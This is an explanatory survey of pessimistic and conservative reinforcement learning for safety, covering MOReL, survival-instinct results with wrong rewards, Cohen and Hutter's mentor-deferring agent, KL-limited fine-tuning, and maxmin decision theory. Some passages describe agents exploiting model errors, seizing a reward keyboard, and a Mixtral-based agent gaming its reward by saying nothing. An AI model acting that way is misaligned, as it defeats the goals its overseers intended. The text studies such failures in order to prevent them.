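MOReL, an algorithm by Kidambi and colleagues, learns a model of how actions change the world and sends the agent to a permanent HALT state where the model's predictions are unreliable. To identify these cases, it marks each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the algorithm can guarantee that its predicted next-state probabilities are within a total variation distance of α from the true ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. MOReL may mark a pair as unknown even when its predictions are accurate, because it cannot guarantee their accuracy.

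In practice, Kidambi and colleagues can't calculate this distance because they don't know the true probabilities. So they train four neural networks on the record and mark a combination as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

In the modified model, every unknown combination leads to HALT, which pays −κ at every step. When κ equals the maximum reward R, a policy's value in this model can exceed its real value only by a small amount due to errors about the starting state and the known combinations. The modified model therefore provides an approximate lower confidence bound for whole policies. The agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most the planning error and an error for the starting state, plus

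(4γR / (1 − γ)²) × α + (2R / (1 − γ)) × (expected value of γ^T)

γ is the discount factor, and T is the hitting time, the step at which the best policy first reaches an unknown combination in the real environment. The table shows the last term for a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99.

| Step at which the best policy meets unknown territory | Last term of the bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 73 |
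| 500 | 1.3 |
| Never | 0 |

All real values lie between −100 and 100, so a bound of 200 allows any possible loss. At step 500, discounting has made the unknown region almost irrelevant. The bound also requires a very accurate model, because the model-error term with these numbers is 39,600 × α, which falls below 1 only if α is less than about 0.000025.

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on simulated robots and compared it with an agent that planned in the learned model without a safeguard. The unprotected agent often did well at first, but its real performance could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests that it had begun to exploit errors in the model. MOReL improved much more steadily, and its predicted values never rose far above the real ones. Its performance depended heavily on the quality of the recorded data, with a score of 3,663 using recordings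 of a partially trained four-legged robot and 1,001 using recordings of random actions.

### Adapting HALT to gaps in a goal

MOReL doesn't detect gaps in a goal's definition. Kidambi and colleagues assume a known reward function and say that the algorithm could otherwise learn rewards from data. If a robot has driven over lava often enough for the model to predict what happens there, the detector marks lava as known, and the planner uses whatever reward the function returns.

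To handle uncovered states, MOReL would need a second test that sends the agent to HALT when its predicted next state is one the goal's definition doesn't cover. A conservative concept could determine which states are covered. MOReL would still need its original test, because an agent that predicts badly can't tell whether an action will lead to an uncovered state.

The agent would also have to apply the floor before it looks up a reward. In MOReL's formal definition, the agent still receives the ordinary reward for an unknown state-action pair, and the penalty of −κ per step begins one step later. This does little harm if the maximum reward and κ are both 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, because entering an unknown pair is then worth at most 1 − 99 = −98. But if the goal doesn't cover that pair and returns a meaningless reward of 500, entering it is worth 500 − 99 = 401, more than any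 real policy can earn. If the goal returns no reward at all, the value can't be calculated.

The designer would also have to choose κ by its effect on the agent's choices, because R doesn't limit how bad an uncovered state could be. The guarantee would change too, because it compares the agent with the best policy in the real environment, and a policy that enters uncovered states has no true value. A natural replacement is the best policy that stays within states that the goal covers and the agent can predict. This policy never reaches HALT, so the last term of the bound is 0. If uncovered states count as HALT in the real environment too, the agent does almost as well as this policy, apart from errors in modeling and planning. But the new guarantee doesn't measure what the agent gives up by avoiding uncovered states, some of which may be very good.

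### Lowering values directly

Conservative Q-learning is a popular method that doesn't need a model of the environment. It learns a value for each action in each state and lowers the values of actions that are missing from the record. The designer sets the strength of this pessimism with a coefficient. In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison on 12 sets of robot recordings, conservative Q-learning averaged 54.9 and MOReL averaged 64.4, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

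*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to agents that learn before anyone gives them a task. An existing method overestimated the values of unrecorded actions for every task, and its estimates rose as the recordings became fewer and poorer. In one test, the recordings contained no leftward movements, and the agent had to learn to reach two targets. The ordinary agent reached neither, while an agent that lowered the values of unrecorded actions for all tasks reached both. This form of pessimism depends only on which actions were recorded, so it works the same way whether or not the goal covers a state.

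Disagreement between models can be a poor guide to unreliable predictions when events are abrupt. For example, a ball dropped on a sharp ridge rolls either left or right, but a model that averages the outcomes may predict that it stays on top. A recent method by Fang and colleagues uses a network that gives each possible next state a score called an energy, which is low for plausible states. The network learns from real next states and from artificial ones that are only slightly wrong, so that it can recognize small departures from the recorded data. If even the most plausible next state has too high an energy, the method ends the simulated sequence there.

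Fang and colleagues then value an action at

reward + γ × (average of the models' values for what follows) − λ × (standard deviation of those values)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Measuring disagreement about values rather than predicted states focuses the penalty on errors that could change a decision. But if every model ends every simulated sequence, all the values are 0, so their standard deviation is 0 too and the penalty disappears. It then can't stop the agent from preferring that 0 to familiar states with negative values. MOReL's HALT state avoids this problem because it keeps charging the agent after the sequence ends.

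### Learning from the wrong rewards

The one-legged robot that stayed upright after learning from zero, random or negated rewards came from an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, some on the true rewards and the others on one of these three replacements.

The experiments used five algorithms. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The others were conservative Q-learning; IQL, which has no explicit pessimism; and the decision transformer, which learns to continue recorded sequences of actions. The table shows ATAC's scores on four sets of recordings, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Imitation" is an agent that copies the recorded actions.

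| Recordings | Recorded behavior | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Two-legged walker, medium skill | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, medium and expert skill | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

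With the medium-skill hopper recordings, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true ones. The hopper stayed upright for an average of 457 of a possible 1,000 steps in those recordings, while agents trained on wrong rewards averaged at least 997. But for the cheetah, which can't end an episode early by falling, agents trained on wrong rewards did worse than an agent that imitated the recordings.

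The choice of algorithm also mattered. On the medium-skill walker recordings, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with true rewards, but 2.0 when the rewards were replaced with zeros, 1.2 with random rewards and 14.5 with negated ones, so a method can lower the values of unfamiliar actions and still depend heavily on correct rewards.

The results were similarly mixed for 15 tasks with a robot arm. In peg insertion, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 83% to 92% with wrong ones. In drawer opening, imitation succeeded 88% of the time. ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with true rewards, but only 35% with all-zero rewards and 41% with random ones.

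Li and colleagues chose settings for most of the algorithms in a way that helped the agents with wrong rewards. For each combination of recordings and rewards, they tried up to four settings, kept the one with the best true score, and then ran it again with new random seeds. A designer who didn't know the true rewards couldn't select settings this way.

They also deleted the recorded steps in which the hopper or walker fell, because otherwise falling would have counted as familiar. To isolate the effect of this deletion, they repeated it with the true rewards. On the medium-skill hopper recordings, ATAC scored 88.1, below the 94.0 it scored with zero rewards. On recordings of a hopper taking random actions, the deletion raised its score with true rewards from 5.6 to 18.8, close to the 22.6 it scored with zero rewards. The deletion therefore explains much of the apparent advantage of wrong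 rewards on the random-action recordings, but not on the medium-skill ones.

### Why the agent stays inside its record

Li and colleagues explain these results by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a different problem from the one its designer wrote down. In that problem, the agent must maximize the recorded rewards without leaving the states and actions in the dataset. They call the resulting behavior a survival instinct.

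The proof covers every reward function that matches the recorded labels inside the record and takes any value from −R to 1 outside it. These functions resemble candidate readings of a goal, since they agree on everything the agent has seen and differ elsewhere. Li and colleagues show that several pessimistic algorithms, including MOReL, have a small loss under all of these functions at once. One of these functions heavily penalizes leaving the record, so an agent that often left would have a large loss under it.

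For example, suppose the labels give every policy a value between 0 and 100, and the algorithm guarantees a loss of at most 1 under each of these functions. One function subtracts 1,000 for every step outside the record. The agent can gain at most 100 from the labels by leaving, compared with the best policy that stays inside. Its expected discounted number of steps outside is therefore at most (100 + 1)/1,000, or about 0.1. Doubling the penalty to 2,000 halves this limit if the algorithm's guarantee still holds.

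This argument applies to gaps in a goal if the goal covers every state in the agent's record. All uncovered states then lie outside the record, so a pessimistic agent avoids them without needing to recognize them, even if the goal returns absurd rewards for them. The proof requires some policy that stays inside the record and enough data to support that policy. It also treats every unrecorded state as unfamiliar, so an algorithm that generalizes from similar states could weaken the protection. For example, it might treat a hot, bright cell as familiar after seeing hot cells and bright cells but never a cell that was both.

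Li and colleagues tested a version of this approach for safety. They took 16 sets of recordings from simulated navigation tasks, deleted every step that incurred a safety cost, and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 sets. The best specialized safety algorithm for each set, which used all the data and was given the limit, did so on seven. But in four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, so deleting bad states from a record doesn't always keep an agent out of them. Someone must also identify those states in the data, which is harder for uncovered states than for collisions that a simulator counts.

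### Favourable and unfavourable records

Staying inside the dataset is useful only if the policies that stay there are good. Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also does nearly as well as possible under the true reward. Their main theorem is that if the dataset has a strong positive bias and includes everything the best policy does, a sufficiently pessimistic agent with enough data can train on any of the wrong rewards the condition covers and still perform almost optimally under the true reward, while seldom leaving the dataset.

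Such a bias arises in a simple grid where an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. The recorded trips end early if the agent touches lava, continue until a time limit if it wanders, and last forever if it reaches the key, because it stays there. Pessimistic value iteration gives the lowest value to trips that end early, so it learns to reach the key even when the rewards are zero, random or negated. An agent that imitates the recordings fails because it also copies the trips that ended badly.

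The hopper recordings have a similar bias, since the runs in which the robot stays upright longest also tend to have the highest true scores. For the robot arm, Li and colleagues created the bias by ending an episode when the arm succeeded and marking success as a permanent state. In the original version, successful and failed attempts both last 500 steps, so length doesn't distinguish them. Recordings of an optimal policy also have the bias, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally.

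More varied data can weaken the bias. The hopper recordings from many different policies contain several ways to stay within the recorded data for a long time, and some of them perform poorly. On these recordings, ATAC scored 101.5 with true rewards but only 48.1 with negated ones. More varied data can thus raise the best performance an agent could learn while making the agent depend more on the rewards. For a designer who doesn't trust the goal, narrow data limits the damage from wrong rewards but also leaves out useful policies.

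Li and colleagues warn that if a record is biased against what its user wants, a pessimistic agent may behave badly even with the right rewards. Their example is social prejudice in recorded decisions, which a designer can't easily correct by relabeling the data with a different reward. Suppose a company has rejected every qualified applicant from one group. If the agent gives the floor value to accepting such an applicant because the record contains no examples, raising the reward for fair decisions in the recorded cases won't change that. The designer would have to add examples of fair decisions to the record.

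## Avoiding unprecedented events and asking for help

An agent that can ask for help while it acts isn't limited to a fixed record. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that assumes the worst about anything new and hands some decisions to a mentor (a person or trusted policy). They prove that the agent probably won't cause certain events that have never happened before, even if nobody can define those events.

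### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

The agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinite. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's next action and everything that has happened so far. The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1.
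2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected discounted reward under any model in this set. Cohen and Hutter call this the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, as the maxmin rule requires.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar plan is worth 0.6 under all of them, while a new plan is worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, so it values the new plan at 0.7 and chooses it. With β at 0.99, it also considers the third model, so it values the new plan at 0 and chooses the familiar one.

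Because a pessimistic agent avoids exploring, the mentor explores instead. The agent keeps a second list of models that predict the mentor's actions, and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. For example, if the pessimistic value is 0.6, the mentor would earn 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 10% chance of deferring.

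The agent also defers whenever its pessimistic value is 0, which happens when every policy earns nothing under some model in the set. Real rewards must always stay above some small positive number, so 0 is lower than any reward the agent will receive.

### The theorem on respecting precedent

An event here is any condition on the history and the latest action, such as the agent having just pressed a red button. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for the agent's whole lifetime, only the mentor can make an event happen for the first time, with probability at least

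1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model and c is the relative weight of an altered version of it. The proof has five steps:

1. For each event, the agent's list contains an altered model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever.
2. Until the event happens, the two models make identical predictions. No evidence can separate them, so the altered model's weight stays at c times the true model's weight.
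3. The true model's weight seldom falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, because otherwise a gambler could make an average profit from fair bets.
4. The models outside the agent's set have a combined weight below 1 − β. The altered model must therefore be in the set as long as its own weight is above 1 − β.
5. Any policy that would immediately cause the event then has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a positive value, or defers if there isn't one.

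The agent can therefore fail only if the true model's weight falls to (1 − β)/c, and the third step limits the chance of this to (1 − β)/(c × w). This limit doesn't grow with the number of events, because if the true model's weight stays above (1 − β)/c, the agent respects precedent for every event with a relative weight of at least c.

Nobody has to list the events, but the models the agent considers must include the altered ones. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers events that a program can check for within those limits. Entering a state that the goal doesn't cover could be such an event. The agent would probably avoid being the first to enter one, even though nobody had specified which states the goal covers. If the mentor entered one, the event would no longer be unprecedented, and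 the theorem would stop applying to it.

The theorem restricts only the action that completes an event, not earlier actions that lead to it. In a summary of the work on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen points out that taking an action that will probably lead to disaster is itself an event. But predicting the disaster may require more computation than the limits allow.

### How close β must be to 1

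Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and the altered model's relative weight is 0.001, so c × w is 0.00001. To keep the chance of failure at or below 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999. With β at 0.99, the formula gives a probability of at least −999, which guarantees nothing.

If the mentor acts alone for a while before the agent starts, the true model's weight can rise. At a weight of 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough. The mentor's actions don't change c as long as the event hasn't happened, because c depends on how complicated the event is. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, an event that adds 10 bits has a relative weight of about 0.001, and one that adds 30 bits has about one in a billion. In the first example, the 30-bit event would require 1 − β to be about 10^−13.

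A β this high forces the agent to defer to the mentor at some ordinary moments. Reaching the thousandth step is an unprecedented event that happens whatever the agent does. If its relative weight is also 0.001, the theorem implies that the mentor chooses the action at that step with at least 99% probability. The same applies to any other event that is equally simple and unavoidable.

### Matching the mentor, and departing from it

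Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually approaches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, and the probability of deferring approaches zero. As evidence accumulates, all the models in the agent's set come to predict the results of the agent's actual behavior accurately. If the mentor could do much better, the agent would keep deferring from time to time. Its models would then become accurate about the reward from the mentor's behavior, and the pessimistic value of copying the mentor would rise until the agent did so.

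These results don't specify how long this takes, or imply that the agent ever stops asking. If it deferred with probability 1/t at step t, it would ask about 14 times in the first million steps and would never stop completely. Cohen and Hutter note that limits on total loss are impossible in fully general environments, because an agent may fall into a trap it couldn't have foreseen.

An agent that does better than its mentor may also behave in noticeably different ways. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. Whatever β is, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. An observer who starts out undecided between a fair coin and a slightly biased one will eventually be 99% sure that the coin is biased. If the mentor had made every choice, the chance of the observer ever becoming that sure would have been at most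 about 1%.

With a high enough β, the agent's choices bring the observer close to certainty, and one of the mentor's flips probably completes the event. An event that the mentor alone would rarely cause can therefore become certain when the agent and the mentor share control. This is consistent with the precedent theorem, which limits only who takes the last step.

### Whether a safe agent would be useful

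The guarantees hold only if the agent's list of world-models includes the true one. This is a mild assumption if the list contains every computable model, but then no real computer could do the calculations. The theorem also doesn't restrict the mentor's actions, so the mentor must avoid causing a catastrophe, though the mentor doesn't have to recognize every catastrophe.

Cohen concedes in the post that it is "not clear" how useful the agent would be with a β high enough to make people confident of its safety. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it acts for itself, and it might never become much better than a human. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah interprets this as a risk that a safe agent would always defer and so be useless. The proof rules out permanent deferral for any β below 1, but it doesn't limit how long the agent could keep deferring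 almost all the time.

Shah compares the proposal to impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world too much. In both cases, Shah is unsure whether a method that ignores what people value can be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Shah still thinks people underrate the point that preventing drastic actions in new situations would be enough to avoid existential catastrophe.

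Cohen suspects that a much lower β would prevent some of the worst failures. Suppose people reward an agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. One world-model predicts the reward from how satisfied the operators are, and another predicts it from which keys someone presses. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward under the second model but a low one under the first, so an agent with both models in its set gives this plan a low pessimistic value. The two models act as two possible readings of a goal. Cohen and Hutter describe the argument as informal, and it works only if the satisfaction model has enough weight to be in the set.

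### Imitation as a safety constraint

The same approach can apply to predictions of a person's behavior. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an agent that copies a demonstrator but deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, using the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that the agent asks for help. Suppose one plausible model gives turning left a probability of 0.7 and turning right 0.3, while another gives 0.5 to each. The agent turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.2. The paper proves an upper limit on how likely an event can be when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in control.

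*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this imitator to address a weakness in a common safety method. In that method, developers train a language model to imitate human text, then train it to earn rewards while limiting its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the original model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, this limit may do little to constrain the trained model after a simple unprecedented event.

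For every model of the demonstrator, there is an altered one that behaves identically until an unprecedented event and then pursues the reward regardless of the consequences. Evidence from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the imitator has to give the altered behavior some probability. If describing the switch takes 20 bits, that probability is at least about one in a million, however much data the imitator has seen. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by a little over 20 bits can then adopt the altered behavior permanently. Altered models make the 2020 agent cautious because it plans for the worst of them, but they make reckless behavior look permissible to an agent that only has to stay close to an imitator.

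Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The model acted as a teacher and earned more reward when a student's replies sounded more positive. With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching 89% of the time. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit a simple behavior that an imitator fails to rule out, but not that behavior with a very high reward is generally simple, as the theory assumes.

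With high probability, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Limiting an agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as limiting its divergence from the demonstrator, and it rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes ask for help. The cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, so it cannot keep asking at a constant rate, but it could ask with probability 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 times in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues had no practical version of the imitator to test.

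*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same limit on how far the true model's weight can fall. From this, it derives an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm, based on the most alarming plausible theory.

### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference because it is often intractable in complex environments. At each step, their agent receives an input and chooses an action, which has some probability of avoiding an irreparable error. The product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They assume local generalization: if the agent uses a mentor's action for a similar input instead of the mentor's action for the current one, the probability of avoiding an error at that step falls by at most L times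 the distance between the inputs.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero will, in some cases, almost certainly cause a catastrophe even though its mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose a million inputs fall evenly into 10,000 intervals, each with its own safe action, and a wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 intervals. If half the guesses are wrong, the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

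If an agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn, it can ask for help at a rate that approaches zero as the number of steps grows, while its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor also approaches zero. A class with finite VC dimension is simple enough, for example, provided that the inputs aren't too concentrated in a few places.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where actions have permanent effects. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. If the mentor has chosen the same action in a recorded state close enough to the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor and records the answer. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the closeness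 requirement limits how bad each one can be.

Over T steps in an n-dimensional space, the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor each grow at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows the resulting limit on the share of steps on which the agent asks, ignoring constant factors.

| Dimensions | Share after a million steps | Share after a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
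| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

With many dimensions, the agent therefore takes an extremely long time to become self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with some recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions it has to ask.

Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure of success than Cohen and Hutter. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state, while Cohen and Hutter compare the two policies from the agent's current situation. Suppose that one of two untried actions leads to a high reward forever, and the other to a low reward forever. Under Plaut and colleagues' measure, an agent that takes the wrong action falls further behind the mentor at every later step. That agent can still satisfy Cohen and Hutter's performance result, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there.

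The agent in the 2025 paper learns only from the mentor's actions and never observes rewards, so a meaningless reward in an uncovered state can't mislead it. But it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, who may be far from optimal. The agent must also measure exactly how far a new state is from the states in its records. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

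### Doing nothing instead of asking

A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1, but the reward could be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows one input where the policy works well and that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

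The agent draws a boundary around the good input at a distance of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. Outside the boundary, it always does nothing. Inside, it divides the space into small regions and follows the policy in each one until the results show it is harmful. If L is 1, the loss from a mistake inside the boundary is at most about 14, which is small compared with a million steps. For any fixed source of inputs, the agent's average loss per step approaches zero.

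Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if all the inputs are too far from the good one. The policy might be excellent or disastrous on those inputs, and doing nothing provides no evidence about which. A mentor could provide that evidence without the agent taking the risk.

### A large negative reward in place of the worst case

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the 2020 design. The agent maximizes expected value instead of planning for the worst model. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has received good rewards for a long time, it has little to gain from a new plan and possibly a great deal to lose. With L at 1,000, an agent that reliably earns 0.7 per step will reject a plan that could earn 1 per step if it sees more than a 0.03% chance of getting −1,000 per step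 forever.

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value is −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple unprecedented event before a mentor does. Their bound is tighter than the 2020 bound because it doesn't depend on the complexity of the true environment.

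They also prove how fast the agent catches up with the best of several mentors. The number of steps on which it is significantly worse grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). If constant factors were small, that would be about 10,000 of the first million steps, but these factors can be huge. One term in their bound on the agent's total squared shortfall is 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). When L is 1,000, this term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until T reaches about 2 × 10^20.

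The mentors' involvement also declines slowly. At step t, the agent starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, mentors control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth, even if the agent's expected value never falls low enough to make it defer.

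## Whether ignorance justifies assuming the worst

Floor values and Cohen and Hutter's agent both use the maxmin rule, which picks the option whose worst expected value is highest. Decision theorists have long disagreed about when it is rational to follow this rule. Most of their arguments concern agents that don't know how probable events are, whereas an agent facing an uncovered state doesn't know how good that state is.

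### Ellsberg's urns and the axioms behind maxmin

In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald suggested minimizing the worst expected loss when nobody knows how probable the states of the world are. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derive this rule from assumptions about an agent's preferences. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person can win $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No probabilities fit these preferences, because red and black in urn B would each need a probability below one half, but the two must add up to 1.

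Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that these people consider many probabilities for urn B and value each bet at its lowest expected utility. If the chance of red could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour in urn B is worth $30, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

Now suppose the person flips a fair coin to choose the colour in urn B. Whatever colour the ball is, the chance of winning is one half, so this bet is worth $50 even though it mixes two bets worth $30. Two axioms allow for such hedging:

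- Uncertainty aversion: if an agent is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Certainty independence: mixing two options with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better if the third has the same result in every state of the world.

Expected utility theory applies the second axiom to any third option, which would make the coin flip worthless. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that their two axioms and some more common ones, such as transitivity, hold exactly when the agent follows the maxmin rule for some set of probabilities.

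The theorem leaves the size of this set open, so the axioms allow an agent to assume the worst but don't require it. An agent can satisfy all of them with a single probability distribution or with every possible distribution. To apply the theorem to an uncovered state, the agent can treat the correct reading of its goal as an unknown fact about the world. In the example of plans A, B and C, the uncovered state is worth 100, 0 or −200 under the three readings. The maxmin rule values it at −200 only if the agent's set includes a distribution that makes the worst reading certain. If the agent knows that this reading has a probability of at most 10%, the lowest expected value is 0.1 × −200 + 0.9 × 0 = −20. Plan B is then worth 10.4, more than plan A's 10.

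It is also unclear what Ellsberg's example shows about rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which these preferences were rarer than researchers usually assume. It also describes another explanation for them, that people suspect the person offering the bet has an advantage. That would be a reason to distrust an opponent, but not to assume the worst whenever information is missing.

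### Harsanyi's objection and less pessimistic rules

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected to a simpler rule, maximin, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin favors the dull job, however small the risk.

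Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can avoid this result. Suppose the New York job is worth 10, the Chicago job 100 and death −1,000,000. If the probability of a crash is at most one in a million, the Chicago option has a worst expected value of about 99. Harsanyi's objection applies in full only if the agent can't rule out any probability of a crash. An agent that uses a floor is in an intermediate position, because it considers how likely a plan is to reach an uncovered state but ignores how plausible each reading is in that state.

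The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that maxmin appears too pessimistic and lists several alternatives. One, based on a rule by Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best expected values, with more weight on the worst for a more pessimistic agent. If the agent can't rule out any probabilities for the three readings, it chooses plan A when the weight on the worst value is above 43%, plan B when it is between 29% and 43%, and plan C when it is below 29%. Another rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one of the probability distributions. Each of the three plans is best under one of the readings, so this rule permits them all.

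These rules use the same information and differ only in how they respond to it. Wyeth and Hutter don't think that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the probability missing from a hypothesis. A common proposal is to scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1. In the earlier example, observations worth 10 and 4 had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. Scaling raises these to 0.375 and 0.625, for an expected value of 6.25, compared with 5.8 under the worst case.

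### Broken plans and unwanted information

The maxmin rule can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent wins $100 if a random marble is yellow, and it can choose either red or blue as a second winning colour. It picks blue because it then wins on exactly 60 of the 90 marbles, which makes the bet worth $66.67. With red, it might win on as few as 30, so the bet is worth only $33.33 under this rule.

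Now suppose that someone announces whether the marble is yellow before the agent picks.

1. The agent plans to pick blue if the marble isn't yellow, because this plan still wins on 60 marbles.
2. It hears that the marble isn't yellow and updates every distribution in its set. The probability of red is now at least one third, but the probability of blue could be zero.
3. It therefore picks red, contrary to its plan.

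An agent that foresees this values the bet at only $33.33 if there is an announcement, so it would pay up to $33.33 not to hear the announcement.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behavior that most economists would consider absurd, including aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that an agent who refuses information is making a trade-off. It gives up information of some value in order to stay committed to its original plan. If it could commit to that plan in some other way, the information would do no harm. Klaus Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but he argues that a rational agent should look for robust options and that doing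 so can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

Another reply changes how the agent updates. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that combines the maxmin rule with a method for learning from observations. When an observation rules out some events, the agent keeps a record of what they contributed to the original expected value, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In the marble example, every distribution retains the probability it gave to yellow. Picking blue still scores two thirds under all of them, while picking red may score only one third, so the agent follows its plan. The drawback is that its choice depends on what it would have won if the marble had been yellow, even though it knows the marble isn't.

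Theories of this kind have to give up a desirable property. According to *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020), some let agents depart from their plans, while others let outcomes that are no longer possible affect a choice. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for simple decisions in which the environment has no changing state. Its worst-case loss was lower than that of classical agents when the environment's probabilities were unknown.

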